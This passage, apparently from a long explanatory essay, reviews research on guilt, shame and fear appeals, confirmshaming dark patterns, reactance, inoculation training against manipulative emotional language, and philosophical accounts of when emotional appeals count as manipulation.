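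#### Which guilt appeals do better

Peng and colleagues compared groups of studies to find out what accounts for the variation:

| Comparison | Average *g* (number of studies) |
|---|---|
| Blamed the reader, or only described the harm | 0.08 (12), 0.36 (14) |
| Presented the cause as controllable, or did not | 0.18 (18), 0.22 (8) |
| Presented the cause as changeable, or did not | 0.23 (16), 0.09 (10) |
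| Suggested a way to make amends, or did not | 0.22 (23), −0.20 (3) |
| Victim was close to the reader, a stranger, or non-human or other | 0.20 (8), 0.15 (9), 0.27 (8) |
| Told a story, or did not | 0.32 (11), 0.15 (15) |
| Used text only, or text with images | 0.32 (8), 0.18 (11) |
| Concerned education, the environment, health, or advertising | 0.34 (7), 0.23 (11), −0.01 (2), −0.11 (2) |
| Measured the effect at once, within a week, or later | 0.21 (23), 0.13 (2), −0.03 (1) |

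The most surprising result is that messages that blamed the reader had much smaller effects than messages that only described someone's suffering, since in theory people have to accept responsibility before they feel guilty. When Peng and colleagues adjusted for the other theoretical factors, blame was still associated with an effect 0.28 smaller, though the confidence interval (−0.60 to 0.04) just included zero.

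There are several possible explanations. A reader can admit to causing a problem and still reject the blame. The parent may agree that nobody has tested the alarm but say that the letting agent promised it was new. Descriptions of suffering may also lead readers to find their own reasons for feeling responsible, and people rarely argue with a conclusion they reached themselves. Or these messages may persuade through sympathy, in which case their success is weak evidence about guilt.

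Messages that suggested a way to make amends did better than those that didn't, as the theory of guilt predicts. But only three studies left the remedy out, and after adjustment the difference of 0.56 had a confidence interval that included zero (−0.44 to 1.56). The advice to include a remedy rests more on the theory and the parallel with fear appeals than on these three studies.

Peng and colleagues report that stressing the reader's control significantly reduced persuasion after adjustment, but the confidence interval in their table runs from −2.54 to 2.24, which is compatible with a very large reduction, a very large increase or no effect. The unadjusted difference, 0.18 against 0.22, is also tiny.

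Some of the other differences may have little to do with guilt. The advantage of stories disappeared after adjustment for other study features, and only one study suggests that the effect fades after a week. Xu and Guo's earlier meta-analysis of health messages found moderate effects, while Peng and colleagues found none in health studies. Peng and colleagues attribute the conflict to counting a wider range of outcomes, but they also had only two health studies.

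Statistical checks found no sign that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. But the four unpublished studies, which included student theses, had an average effect of 0.01, while the published ones averaged 0.22. Four studies are too few to establish that journals favour positive results, but they give reason to suspect that the estimate of 0.19 is somewhat high.

### Why real wrongdoing is a different test

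Effects are much larger in experiments where people have just done something wrong. Typically, the researchers arrange for a participant to break a piece of equipment or ruin someone's work, apparently by accident. Someone then asks the participant for a favour. A review by O'Keefe found that people who had done something wrong were more likely to agree (*r* = 0.28), and a later review by Boster and colleagues found a similar effect (*r* = 0.26).

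With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.28 is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.58, three times the average effect of guilt appeals. A message is unlikely to have as large an effect. The participant already knows that she broke the equipment, but a leaflet first has to persuade its readers that they are responsible, and they can dispute the accusation.

The participant also may not connect the favour with an attempt to make her feel guilty, because she thinks she had an accident and then happened to meet someone who needed help. By contrast, a parent who reads "You haven't tested the alarm since you moved in" can see that someone chose those words to produce a feeling.

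Peng and colleagues also object that guilt may not explain why wrongdoers comply. They may help because they feel generally bad and want to cheer themselves up, or because they want to restore their reputation. Researchers who assume guilt is responsible without measuring it can't rule out these explanations.

A similar objection applies to some of the studies Peng and colleagues included. People who recall hurting a friend have a real offence in mind, which they supplied without the researcher accusing them of anything. This may be why recall had a larger average effect than messages.

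### When readers notice the pressure

O'Keefe also compared guilt appeals that differed in how explicit they were. Across five studies, the more explicit appeals were substantially less persuasive (*r* = −0.26, equivalent to a *d* of about −0.54), although the exact size of the difference is uncertain with so few studies. A simple theory would predict the opposite, since an explicit appeal should leave readers in less doubt about what they did wrong.

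Guilt appeals can also make people angry, which probably limits how well they persuade. In *Guilt Appeals in Advertising* (1995), Coulter and Pinto showed working mothers advertisements that varied in how strongly they appealed to guilt. The moderate ones made the women feel guiltiest, while the strongest tended to make them angry. A more recent meta-analysis by Turner and Rains found that guilt appeals had medium-sized effects on both guilt and anger, but only a small effect on attitudes and intentions. Some people may feel both emotions, with the anger cancelling much of the guilt's effect.

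Readers' beliefs about the sender also affect whether they feel guilty. Cotte, Coulter and Moore (2005), in *Enhancing or disrupting guilt*, found that credible advertisements aroused guilt when they did not seem overtly manipulative. People who inferred that the advertiser was trying to manipulate them did not feel guilty and thought worse of the advertisement and its sponsor.

Guilt appeals are therefore hard to state plainly, a problem that fear appeals largely avoid. A warning about smoke can be blunt without insulting anyone, because the danger comes from the fire. An accusation of neglect is about the reader, and stating it more plainly makes the attempt at persuasion more obvious. Describing the harm and letting the reader draw the conclusion may avoid this problem, which would fit the larger effects of messages that did not assign blame.

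### Why shame is different

In the shame version of the leaflet ("Decent parents test theirs"), the same untested alarm becomes evidence about the reader's character.

Shame makes the problem harder to repair than guilt does. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm tonight makes up for not having pressed it before, but it doesn't so easily show that someone is a decent parent, since one test is compatible with years of neglect. A person who accepts the accusation may see no action that would answer it, and may find it easier to stop reading or to decide that the fire service is being unfair. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues cite research in which apologising was related to guilt but not to shame.

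Miceli and Castelfranchi found that ashamed people may try to restore their self-image instead of withdrawing. The leaflet offers a way to do this by telling readers what decent parents do. The success of a shame appeal may depend on whether people believe the suggested action would make them the right sort of person, or at least make them look like one.

#### What happens when researchers compare them

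Turner, Paquin and Boudewyns (2013), in *Shame-Free Guilt Appeals*, randomly assigned people to see either a guilt appeal or a shame appeal about getting tested for sexually transmitted diseases, then gave them an online questionnaire. Those who saw the shame appeal reported more shame, more anger and a stronger sense that the message was trying to manipulate them. People who felt more shame also tended to feel angrier and more manipulated, whereas guilt was related to neither.

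This result could also explain why guilt appeals provoke anger. A message that criticises what someone did can easily seem to criticise who they are, so a clumsy guilt appeal may shame people by accident. If shame causes most of the anger, a writer could reduce it by criticising only the act. "You haven't tested the alarm" would be safer than "You've been a careless parent", even though the second also refers to past behaviour.

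The experiment can't show that shame caused the anger, because people who were already annoyed by the message may have been more likely to say it shamed them. A message that annoys people can also still lead them to go to a clinic. And because the experiment compared shame only with guilt, it doesn't show how either appeal would compare with a plain reminder to get tested.

Research on alcohol suggests that guilt and shame also suit different kinds of argument. Duhachek, Agrawal and Han (2012), in *Guilt Versus Shame*, tested messages about responsible drinking that stressed either what people gain by drinking less or what they lose by drinking too much. Guilt appeals worked better when the message stressed gains, and shame appeals when it stressed losses, as measured by how much people intended to binge drink and how long they looked at alcohol advertisements.

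Duhachek and colleagues attribute this to how people cope. Guilty people tend to concentrate on solving the problem, and a message about gains helps them do that, such as "Stop at two drinks and you'll be there for your friends on Sunday." Ashamed people tend to concentrate on managing the feeling, which fits better with a message about losses, such as "Keep this up and your friends will stop respecting you." People find a message easier to process and more persuasive when it suits the way they are already coping. A shame appeal can therefore work, but it may have to dwell on consequences that are unpleasant to read about.

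#### Adding to a feeling that is already there

*Emotional Compatibility and the Effectiveness of Antidrinking Messages* (Agrawal and Duhachek, 2010) reports five studies that varied whether other people in an anti-drinking message observed the consequences of a binge or suffered them. The two versions aroused shame and guilt to different degrees. People typically feel shame when others see them in a humiliating state and guilt when they hurt a friend.

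Some anti-drinking advertisements that aroused guilt or shame backfired. Students who already felt these emotions intended to drink more after seeing the advertisements, and did drink more, according to a summary in Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Effectiveness Bank Bulletin* (2013). Agrawal and Duhachek attribute this to defensive processing, in which people protect themselves from a message that would add to a painful feeling they already have.

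This matters for real campaigns because the people who feel worst about their drinking may be the ones a health service most wants to reach. A poster about how shameful drunken behavior is works poorly on someone already ashamed of the night before. However, the experiments involved American students and don't show how often people see such messages when they are already ashamed.

Brennan and Binney (2010) found a similar problem. For *Fear, Guilt, and Shame Appeals in Social Marketing*, they interviewed Australian income support recipients about advertising that urged people to comply with the rules. They concluded that too many negative appeals led people to protect themselves and do nothing. Interviews can reveal reactions that a questionnaire would miss, but people's accounts of how they respond to advertising are weaker evidence than measured changes in their behavior.

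Evidence on shame is much thinner than evidence on guilt. The case against shame appeals rests largely on a few separate experiments and interviews. Several of these compare shame with guilt but include no neutral message, so they can't provide an estimate of shame's average persuasive effect. Shame probably makes people angrier than guilt does, but it is still largely unknown whether it persuades them less, and by how much.

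### Guilt trips between people who are close

Most research concerns messages from organisations to strangers, but in everyday life guilt appeals more often come from partners, parents and friends. Suppose Tom tells his mother he can't visit this weekend, and she replies, "Don't worry about me. I'm used to spending Sundays on my own." This is a guilt trip. She doesn't accuse Tom of anything, but he is likely to infer that he has neglected her and that visiting would put it right.

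Tom's mother is both the person making the appeal and the person he has supposedly harmed. In the charity poster, the charity makes the appeal and Amina is the person in need, so a reader can doubt the charity's motives without doubting that Amina needs water. Tom can't easily question his mother's appeal without also questioning whether she is lonely, and questioning that would give him something else to feel guilty about.

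Wrongdoers tend to feel guiltier when they have hurt a friend or relative than a stranger, partly because they fear losing the relationship. Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton argued in *Guilt: An Interpersonal Approach* (1994) that guilt helps to maintain relationships by encouraging people to treat their partners well, and that it allows a less powerful partner to get their way. For example, a parent who can no longer tell an adult son what to do may still influence him by making him feel guilty.

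Peng and colleagues found no clear advantage for messages about a victim who was close to the reader, with an average effect of 0.20 compared with 0.15 for strangers. This is weak evidence about guilt trips because the close person in those studies was usually someone the message described, whereas Tom has to answer his mother and will see her again.

The indirect wording of many guilt trips is consistent with the research on explicit appeals. "You're a selfish son and you should visit me" would invite an argument about whether Tom is selfish. The mother's actual reply gives him no accusation to deny, and if he objects, she can say that she told him not to worry. She may not have planned any of this, and may just be lonely and reluctant to ask.

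### Confirmshaming

Some websites use shame appeals in the wording of their buttons. For example, a shop might offer a newsletter with a discount and label the two buttons "Yes, save me money" and "No thanks, I like paying full price". People who want to decline have to click on a statement that makes them sound foolish. Harry Brignull, a designer who catalogues manipulative interfaces, named this confirmshaming. It is one of many dark patterns, which are designs that steer or mislead users into choices that benefit the company.

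The definition of confirmshaming on Brignull's site, deceptive.design, mentions both guilt and shame. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2019), a legal study, describes it as framing a choice so that it seems dishonourable or stupid. The wording of the option to decline determines whether guilt or shame is more likely. "No, I'll let the shelter animals go hungry" describes a harmful act, so it resembles a guilt appeal, while "No, I'm not a caring person" is plainly a shame appeal. In either case, the user can put this right with one click, by choosing the option the company wants.

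Unlike most other dark patterns, confirmshaming hides nothing. It works only if people read the shaming button, whereas a pre-ticked box works if they don't notice it. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) found 169 instances in a search of about 11,000 shopping websites and described the pattern as asymmetric because it penalizes only refusal.

#### Does it work?

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to complete realistic shopping tasks on live websites, without telling them that dark patterns had been added to the pages. On one news site, the button for declining alerts read "Alright, the world's changes have nothing to do with me."

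People avoided the choice that the confirmshaming promoted 85.3% of the time. They did much worse with patterns that concealed something:

| Dark pattern | How often people avoided it |
|---|---|
| Confirmshaming | 85.3% |
| Confusing wording, such as double negatives | 46.7% |
| Option selected in advance | 44.1% |
| Hidden information | 17.6% |

Interviews afterwards suggested that some participants felt no shame because they hadn't read the text. Several said they closed pop-ups by reflex after barely glancing at them. One recognised the "moral pressure" but was used to it and could refuse.

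These figures don't measure the persuasive effect of the shaming words. In about 15% of responses, people made the choice the website was designed to encourage, but some of them might have accepted the offer even if the other button had just said "No thanks". The confirmshaming figure also comes from only about 34 encounters, and the participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online. Other people may find the pressure harder to resist.

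A larger experiment had a neutral comparison but combined several dark patterns. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz invented an identity-protection service and offered it to people taking an online survey. Compared with a plain offer, a few mild dark patterns doubled the number who signed up, and adding aggressive ones quadrupled it, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Pattern Research from Lior Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri*. The mild version included a shaming refusal option, "I do not want to protect my data or credit history", quoted in deceptive.design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined*. Other parts of the screen also changed, so the shaming may have caused most of the increase or almost none of it.

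Other studies have the same limitation. *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (Voigt, 2021) compared how two versions of a shop affected annoyance and trust in the brand. One version had a pop-up urging visitors to "Be cool", but that version also slipped a record into their baskets and used a double negative to sign them up for a newsletter, so any difference in annoyance could come from the record rather than the pop-up.

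The closest test of emotional wording on its own used enthusiasm instead of shame. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues asked people in six European countries how much they valued keeping their data private. They then offered them two entertainment packages, one of which was cheaper but shared personal data. The discount was always less than the value the person had put on their privacy, so choosing the cheaper package contradicted their stated preference.

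With a plain design, about 38% of people who had time to think chose the worse option. Emotional wording, in the form of a cheerful label promising suggestions for "new content you'll love", raised this by 6 percentage points, while hiding the information about data sharing raised it by 12. Shame might work better than enthusiasm because it makes refusing unpleasant, or less well because it makes people angry, but this experiment can't show which.

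A refusal can also be uncomfortable to click because it states a real cost. *Enhanced active choice*, by marketing researcher Punam Keller, Harlam and colleagues (2011), tested this approach. People choose between two options whose wording includes the consequences of each, such as saving for retirement or failing to do so. *The Science of Better Choices*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a trial in which 42% of hospital employees said they would get a flu shot when they had to opt in, and 62% when they had to choose yes or no. Keller's method adds the costs to those two answers.

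A button for declining a flu shot could read "I will not get a flu shot, even though it raises my risk of flu", which gives people information relevant to the decision. The confirmshaming version, "No thanks, I enjoy being ill", implies the same risk but also makes people feel silly for declining. If researchers compared the shaming button only with "No thanks", they could mistake the effect of the information for the effect of the shame. A fair test would need a third button that states the risk without the insult.

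## How people resist emotional pressure

Frightened people who doubt a remedy may protect themselves by ignoring the message, as Witte's model predicts. People also resist emotional appeals because they feel pushed or recognise how someone is trying to persuade them.

### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people value their freedom to choose, and that they try to recover it when someone seems to be taking it away. He called this reactance. Suppose the fire service's leaflet read, "You must test your smoke alarm tonight. There is no excuse." A parent might react as follows:

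1. She believes she is free to decide when to test the alarm.
2. The words "must" and "no excuse" suggest that the fire service has decided for her.
3. She feels angry and thinks of objections, such as that the fire service knows nothing about her evening.
4. She reasserts her freedom by throwing the leaflet away or, in an extreme case, by leaving the alarm untested on purpose.

Researchers call it a boomerang effect when people do the opposite of what a message asks. People can feel reactance even when the pressure isn't hostile, such as when someone does them a favour and they sense that they have to return it.

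Researchers usually study reactance by giving two groups the same advice in different words. The forceful version uses phrases such as "must" and "have to", sweeping claims, exclamation marks or statements that the reader has no choice. The milder version uses words such as "could" and "consider".

Researchers call the forceful wording freedom-threatening language, or just threatening language. This is easy to confuse with the threat in a fear appeal, which is a danger to the reader. A message can contain either kind of threat without the other:

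| | Leaves a choice | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Frightening** | "Smoke can kill a sleeping child. You could test your alarm tonight." | "Smoke can kill a sleeping child. You must test your alarm tonight." |
| **Not frightening** | "Alarms need a test now and then. You could do yours tonight." | "Alarms need a test now and then. You must do yours tonight." |

### How much reactance reduces persuasion

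*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. The results generally fitted Brehm's account. Forceful wording made people feel that their freedom was under threat. People who felt this way were angrier and had more objections, and people who reacted like this were less persuaded.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, an article on the analysis, that the link between reactance and persuasion was fairly weak. Results also varied widely between studies, and messages with more forceful features did not reliably provoke a stronger reaction.

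*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found that forceful wording increased anger (*r* = 0.21, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.43) and negative thoughts about the message (*r* = 0.17). People who felt angrier were less persuaded (*r* = −0.23), and so were people who had more negative thoughts (*r* = −0.18).

Multiplying the two correlations for anger gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by making people angry. The result is 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05 (a *d* of about −0.10). Negative thoughts would add to this, but not by their full amount, because anger and negative thoughts tend to occur together.

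Even this small figure may be too high, because the researchers controlled the wording of the messages but not how angry people became. A smoker who doesn't intend to quit may get angry at any advice to quit, in which case his anger is a sign of his resistance rather than its cause. Still, changing "must" to "could" takes a campaign almost no effort, so even a small gain may make the change worthwhile if the advice still sounds important.

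The same meta-analyses found no detectable difference in reactance between messages about what people gain by following advice and messages about what they lose by ignoring it. There were only 12 comparisons, but they suggest that bad news alone does not make people feel pushed. A fear appeal may therefore provoke little reactance if it describes the danger and leaves the decision to the reader.

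#### Pressure without commands

These results apply less clearly to guilt and shame. Ma and colleagues left out studies of behaviour that mainly helps other people, such as organ donation, and many guilt appeals ask for this kind of help. Guilt can also restrict a choice without forceful wording. A parent who reads "your children sleep under it" can still leave the alarm untested, but not without feeling that she has neglected them.

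There is some evidence that people also react to less direct pressure. *When Visual Communication Backfires* reports two experiments with environmental appeals, in which people felt their freedom was more threatened when the pictures showed angry faces instead of happy ones. Using a low camera angle or pairing contrasting images had similar effects.

Hints can provoke reactance too. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (2024), an experiment with 955 people, examined how they respond when someone hints at wanting advice. Participants felt more reactance if they thought the person hinting could have controlled the problem, and those who felt more reactance gave worse advice.

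Indirect guilt trips may work less well when the target thinks the other person caused their own problem. If Tom thinks his mother spends Sundays alone because she keeps turning down her neighbours' invitations, he may resent her hint that she is lonely as much as he would resent a demand that he visit.

### Recognising a tactic

People can also resist persuasion without getting angry. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which describes how people use what they know about persuasion when someone tries to persuade them.

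Consider the company that wrote to Maria, "Ordinary alarms fail when families need them most." In the model, she can draw on three kinds of knowledge:

- **The topic:** how often ordinary alarms fail.
- **The sender:** the company earns money when people sign up for its system.
- **Persuasion itself:** companies that sell security often frighten people first.

Even if Maria knows very little about alarms, she may still respond sensibly because she knows something about salespeople. She first read the sentence as a warning from experts. Once she recognises it as a sales tactic, she sees it as a line that someone wrote to make her sign up. Friestad and Wright called this a change of meaning. She might then look for independent evidence or stop reading.

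Recognising a tactic doesn't always lead people to reject the message. Friestad and Wright assumed that people have goals of their own and judge whether a tactic is appropriate. A parent may notice that the fire service is trying to frighten her, decide that this is reasonable given how dangerous fires are, and test her smoke alarm. People can also mistake an honest warning for a sales trick.

The research on guilt described earlier fits this model, since people who thought an advertiser was manipulating them did not feel guilty. The shopper in *SusBench* who noticed the "moral pressure" in a confirmshaming button and calmly refused also fits it. Reactance theory would predict anger in that situation, but a person who has seen a tactic many times may just find it tiresome.

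### Can people learn to spot emotional manipulation?

Teaching people to recognise a tactic may help them resist it. Most such training is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. The training first warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weak example of such an attempt and explains what is wrong with it. Researchers often call this prebunking when it aims to protect people against misinformation.

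#### In the laboratory

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five short videos, each about a different manipulation technique. One covered emotional language meant to provoke outrage, anger or other strong feelings. About 1,000 Americans watched either this 90-second video or one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, some using manipulative emotional language and others neutral wording.

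The researchers measured how well people distinguished the two kinds of post. They ran the experiment again a year later with another 1,000 or so people:

| What people judged | Effect of the video (*d*) | Effect a year later (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the post was manipulative | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Whether it was trustworthy | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Whether they would share it | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The video had the largest effect on the skill it taught and smaller effects on trust and willingness to share, which matter more if the aim is to stop people being misled.

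The video also covers more than fear appeals. One test headline, "Horrific TV show inspiring kids to do dangerous stunts across the country!", uses alarming language but doesn't recommend any action. The video did not teach people to recognise guilt or shame appeals, so the results provide little evidence about whether training would help with those.

#### On YouTube and Instagram

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran the emotional language video as an advertisement on YouTube. Within a day of watching it, some viewers saw a headline and had to say whether it contained a command, emotional language, a false dichotomy or none of these. They did slightly better than similar people who hadn't seen the video.

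The video's effect was 0.05 on Cohen's *h*, which compares two percentages. This corresponds to a difference of at most 2.5 percentage points. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect of interest was 0.10, twice what they found. Every test headline contained a manipulation technique, so a person who had become quicker to suspect emotional language would have scored higher even if she was no better at telling manipulative headlines from ordinary ones.

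A newer trial, reported in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), had a much larger effect. The researchers showed young British Instagram users a 19-second video about fearmongering that included the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In a quiz up to ten days later, 59.6% of those who had seen the video identified emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38.2% of those who hadn't. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

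There are good reasons to doubt that the video made this much difference. The quiz had one question with two possible answers, so people who guessed would be right half the time. The comparison group did worse than that, which suggests something about the question steered them towards the wrong answer. Only about 1% of those invited answered, and the researchers could not assign people to groups fully at random. The trained group included only people who had watched at least half of the video, and they may have been more interested in the subject from the start. Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped design the video, funded *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*.

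#### Does the training last, and do people use it?

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested how quickly people forget what they learn from a video about emotional language (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). The video's effect on how well people distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones was 0.30 straight after viewing and 0.23 about a month later. When a second video nine days after the first reminded people how to spot the technique, the effect at one month was 0.44. A second video that only warned people about misinformation added little.

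The article is inconsistent about how long the effect lasts. Its discussion says that the effect of the videos lost significance within two weeks unless people had a reminder, and other research has found that it fades within two days. The five-month result from Instagram is therefore unusual, and the people who answered the later quiz were probably different from those who answered the first.

In all these tests, a researcher asked people to look for manipulation. Nobody does this when they are scrolling through their phones. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, put the emotional language video in the middle of a simulated feed and recorded what people shared. They ran four experiments with about 950 people in each:

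- In two experiments, the feed contained real posts from Twitter. The video did not reduce sharing of emotional posts.
- In another, the feed contained invented posts that used several manipulation techniques. The video again made no difference to sharing.
- In the last, the only manipulative posts were ones that used emotional language. People who had seen the video shared fewer of them (*d* = 0.16).

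The experiments with real posts are hard to interpret because an emotional post isn't necessarily manipulative. Sharing a friend's sad news after watching the video doesn't mean someone failed to learn from it. The experiment with several techniques is easier to interpret because its posts included clear examples of what the video had warned about, and people went on sharing them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to apply a lesson when nothing prompts them to.

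Another simulation had a more encouraging result. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in the UK real examples of misinformation and found that inoculation reduced how much they engaged with it. However, the experiment concerned misinformation in general, not emotional appeals in particular.

A test on a real platform was inconclusive. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran the emotional language video as an advertisement on Twitter and found no meaningful change in what people posted. But because of how Twitter delivered the advertisements, only about 7.5% of the people in the study could have seen the video, so even a large effect on them would have been hard to detect in the overall results. The researchers also showed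 that they could get significant effects in opposite directions by analysing different periods, which is a reason to be cautious about field studies that report only one period.

### Could training make people too suspicious?

People who learn to look for manipulation may start to see it where there is none. This would be a serious drawback, because someone who dismisses an honest warning about fires could be worse off than someone who occasionally falls for a sales pitch.

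To find out whether this happens, researchers have to separate better judgement from general suspicion. Suppose that a person reads ten true headlines and ten false ones:

| | True headlines she believes | False headlines she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 5 |
| After training, if she is only more suspicious | 6 | 3 |
| After training, if her judgement is better | 8 | 3 |

She believes fewer false headlines after either kind of training, but the first kind also makes her reject two more true ones. A researcher who looked only at false headlines would call both a success.

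Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of two online games, Bad News and Go Viral!, which teach people about misinformation techniques. The games made players more likely to call any news item false, but did not help them tell true items from false ones when the two were comparable.

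A later reanalysis came to the opposite conclusion. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, had helped develop the videos. Even so, this is stronger evidence about the videos than the earlier reanalysis, which covered fewer experiments and only games.

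The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, accepts that inoculation improves judgement overall, but notes that some versions may slightly reduce trust in ambiguous real news. It adds that a study's design can itself create suspicion, for instance by showing people unusually many false items.

Other ways of fighting misinformation have a similar problem. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could also make people doubt accurate information. Their experiments, reported in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, included 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

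Extra suspicion may be especially unhelpful because people already tend to doubt too much. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarised 303 results from 67 papers. In nearly all of the results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, but in 203 they erred slightly more often by doubting true news than by believing false news.

#### Emotional messages that are true

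Even a perfect measure of suspicion would not solve a further problem with testing resistance to emotional appeals. In their laboratory experiments, Roozenbeek and colleagues compared manipulative emotional posts with neutral ones, so a person who concluded from the video that all emotional language is manipulative would do very well. That person might also reject legitimate emotional appeals, such as the fire service's leaflet.

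The Instagram trial has the same weakness. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that their approach treats appeals to emotion as fallacies by definition, and that a message can be emotional without being fallacious. They reply that a communicator can always present the same content without exploiting people's emotions. But this doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe an emotional message she has already received.

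In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024), Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues tested whether a video about emotional manipulation helps people judge news headlines. They took headlines based on real true and false stories and varied whether each one was emotionally manipulative, so a true headline could be manipulative and a false one calm. Across five studies with 7,286 people, the video helped people spot the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

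When the researchers combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy, people got better at telling true headlines from false ones because they believed more of the true ones. Training may therefore work better if it teaches people to notice an emotional appeal and then ask whether the claim behind it is true.

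## When an emotional appeal is manipulation and when it is sound reasoning

Arousing fear or guilt isn't enough to make a message manipulative, because the message may help people see their situation as it is. A parent who notices that the fire service is trying to frighten her about her smoke alarm still has to decide whether the fear makes sense. House fires kill people in their sleep, so some fear is a fitting response to an alarm that may not work. Someone who breaks a promise likewise has good reason to feel guilty.

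A message can be manipulative even when the emotion it provokes is fitting. A salesman, for example, can use a real danger to rush someone into a bad contract. Philosophers have therefore proposed several further features that might make an appeal manipulative, but they haven't agreed on any of them.

### Aristotle's two views

In the *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle both attacks emotional appeals and teaches speakers how to make them. Near the beginning, he complains that earlier writers on rhetoric focused mostly on stirring up jurors and neglected argument. He writes that moving a juror to anger, envy or pity is like bending a ruler before you use it.

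A chapter later, Aristotle lists emotion as one of a speaker's three means of proof, alongside the speaker's character and the argument. People who feel friendly towards a defendant judge him differently from people who feel hostile, so a speaker needs to know what causes each emotion. Aristotle spends much of the second book explaining these causes.

Scholars disagree about whether these passages are consistent, but Aristotle's account of fear suggests one way to reconcile them. He describes fear as distress at the thought of a harm that is coming soon. To frighten an audience, a speaker has to convince them that a serious harm is close, and evidence can support or undermine that claim. On this reading, his complaint about bent rulers applies to feelings that have no bearing on the case, such as pity for a man's children when the jury has to decide whether he stole anything.

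Aristotle observed that fear makes people deliberate only when they have some hope of escape. Witte's model similarly distinguishes frightened people who believe in a remedy from those who don't.

### Does manipulation bypass reason?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses how literally to take the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, while rational persuasion engages it. A definition that required complete bypassing would exclude nearly every guilt trip. Subliminal advertising would fit that definition if it worked as well as people imagine, because it would change what they buy without any input from their reasoning. Everyday tactics rarely do this. When a mother tells her son that she is used to spending Sundays alone, he thinks about what she said and may conclude that he ought to visit.

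A looser definition could count any non-rational influence as manipulation. This would cover guilt trips, but also many things that people don't usually consider manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell smokers nothing new. A parent who asks a child "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" is appealing more to feeling than to fact. Dressing smartly for an interview creates an impression that one day's clothes can hardly justify.

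Someone could reply that fitting emotions are part of reason, so the pictures and the parent's question count as rational persuasion. This is plausible, but then, by this definition, manipulative appeals are those that arouse the wrong emotions, and we still need to know which emotions those are.

Manipulators also often rely on their targets' reasoning. For example, a politician might quote the Bible only so that religious voters will think he is one of them. His plan depends on voters inferring that someone who shares their faith will probably represent them well.

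Some philosophers therefore no longer describe manipulation as bypassing reason. According to the encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo thinks that a manipulator exploits people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. This fits the politician, but it requires an account of which reasons count. A parent may have a selfish reason to ignore the smoke alarm leaflet, because it would spoil her evening, and a moral reason to act on it. A message that makes her forget her evening interferes with her response to the selfish reason by drawing her attention to the moral one.

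### Faulty emotions

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that beliefs, desires and emotions can all fall short of ideals. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. In his account, a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator regards as falling short of these ideals.

This account works well for fear of real dangers. The people who wrote the fire service's leaflet are manipulating readers if they privately think the danger of fire is trivial, but not if they think fires are as dangerous as the leaflet suggests.

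The account also explains how an appeal can manipulate without containing a lie. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voiceover insinuated that Barry Goldwater, Lyndon Johnson's opponent, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds nothing obviously deceptive in this appeal to fear, although people often treat it as a classic case of manipulation.

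On his 1996 account, the advertisement was manipulative if Johnson's campaign wanted viewers to fear Goldwater more than it thought they should. If the campaign sincerely believed that Goldwater would start a nuclear war, the advertisement was an honest warning.

#### The sincere manipulator

A case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill is harder for Noggle to explain. Klenk (2021) quotes it in full in *(Online) manipulation*. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he keeps telling her that both her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows how guilty this will make her feel, and he thinks she should feel guilty. She cancels the trip.

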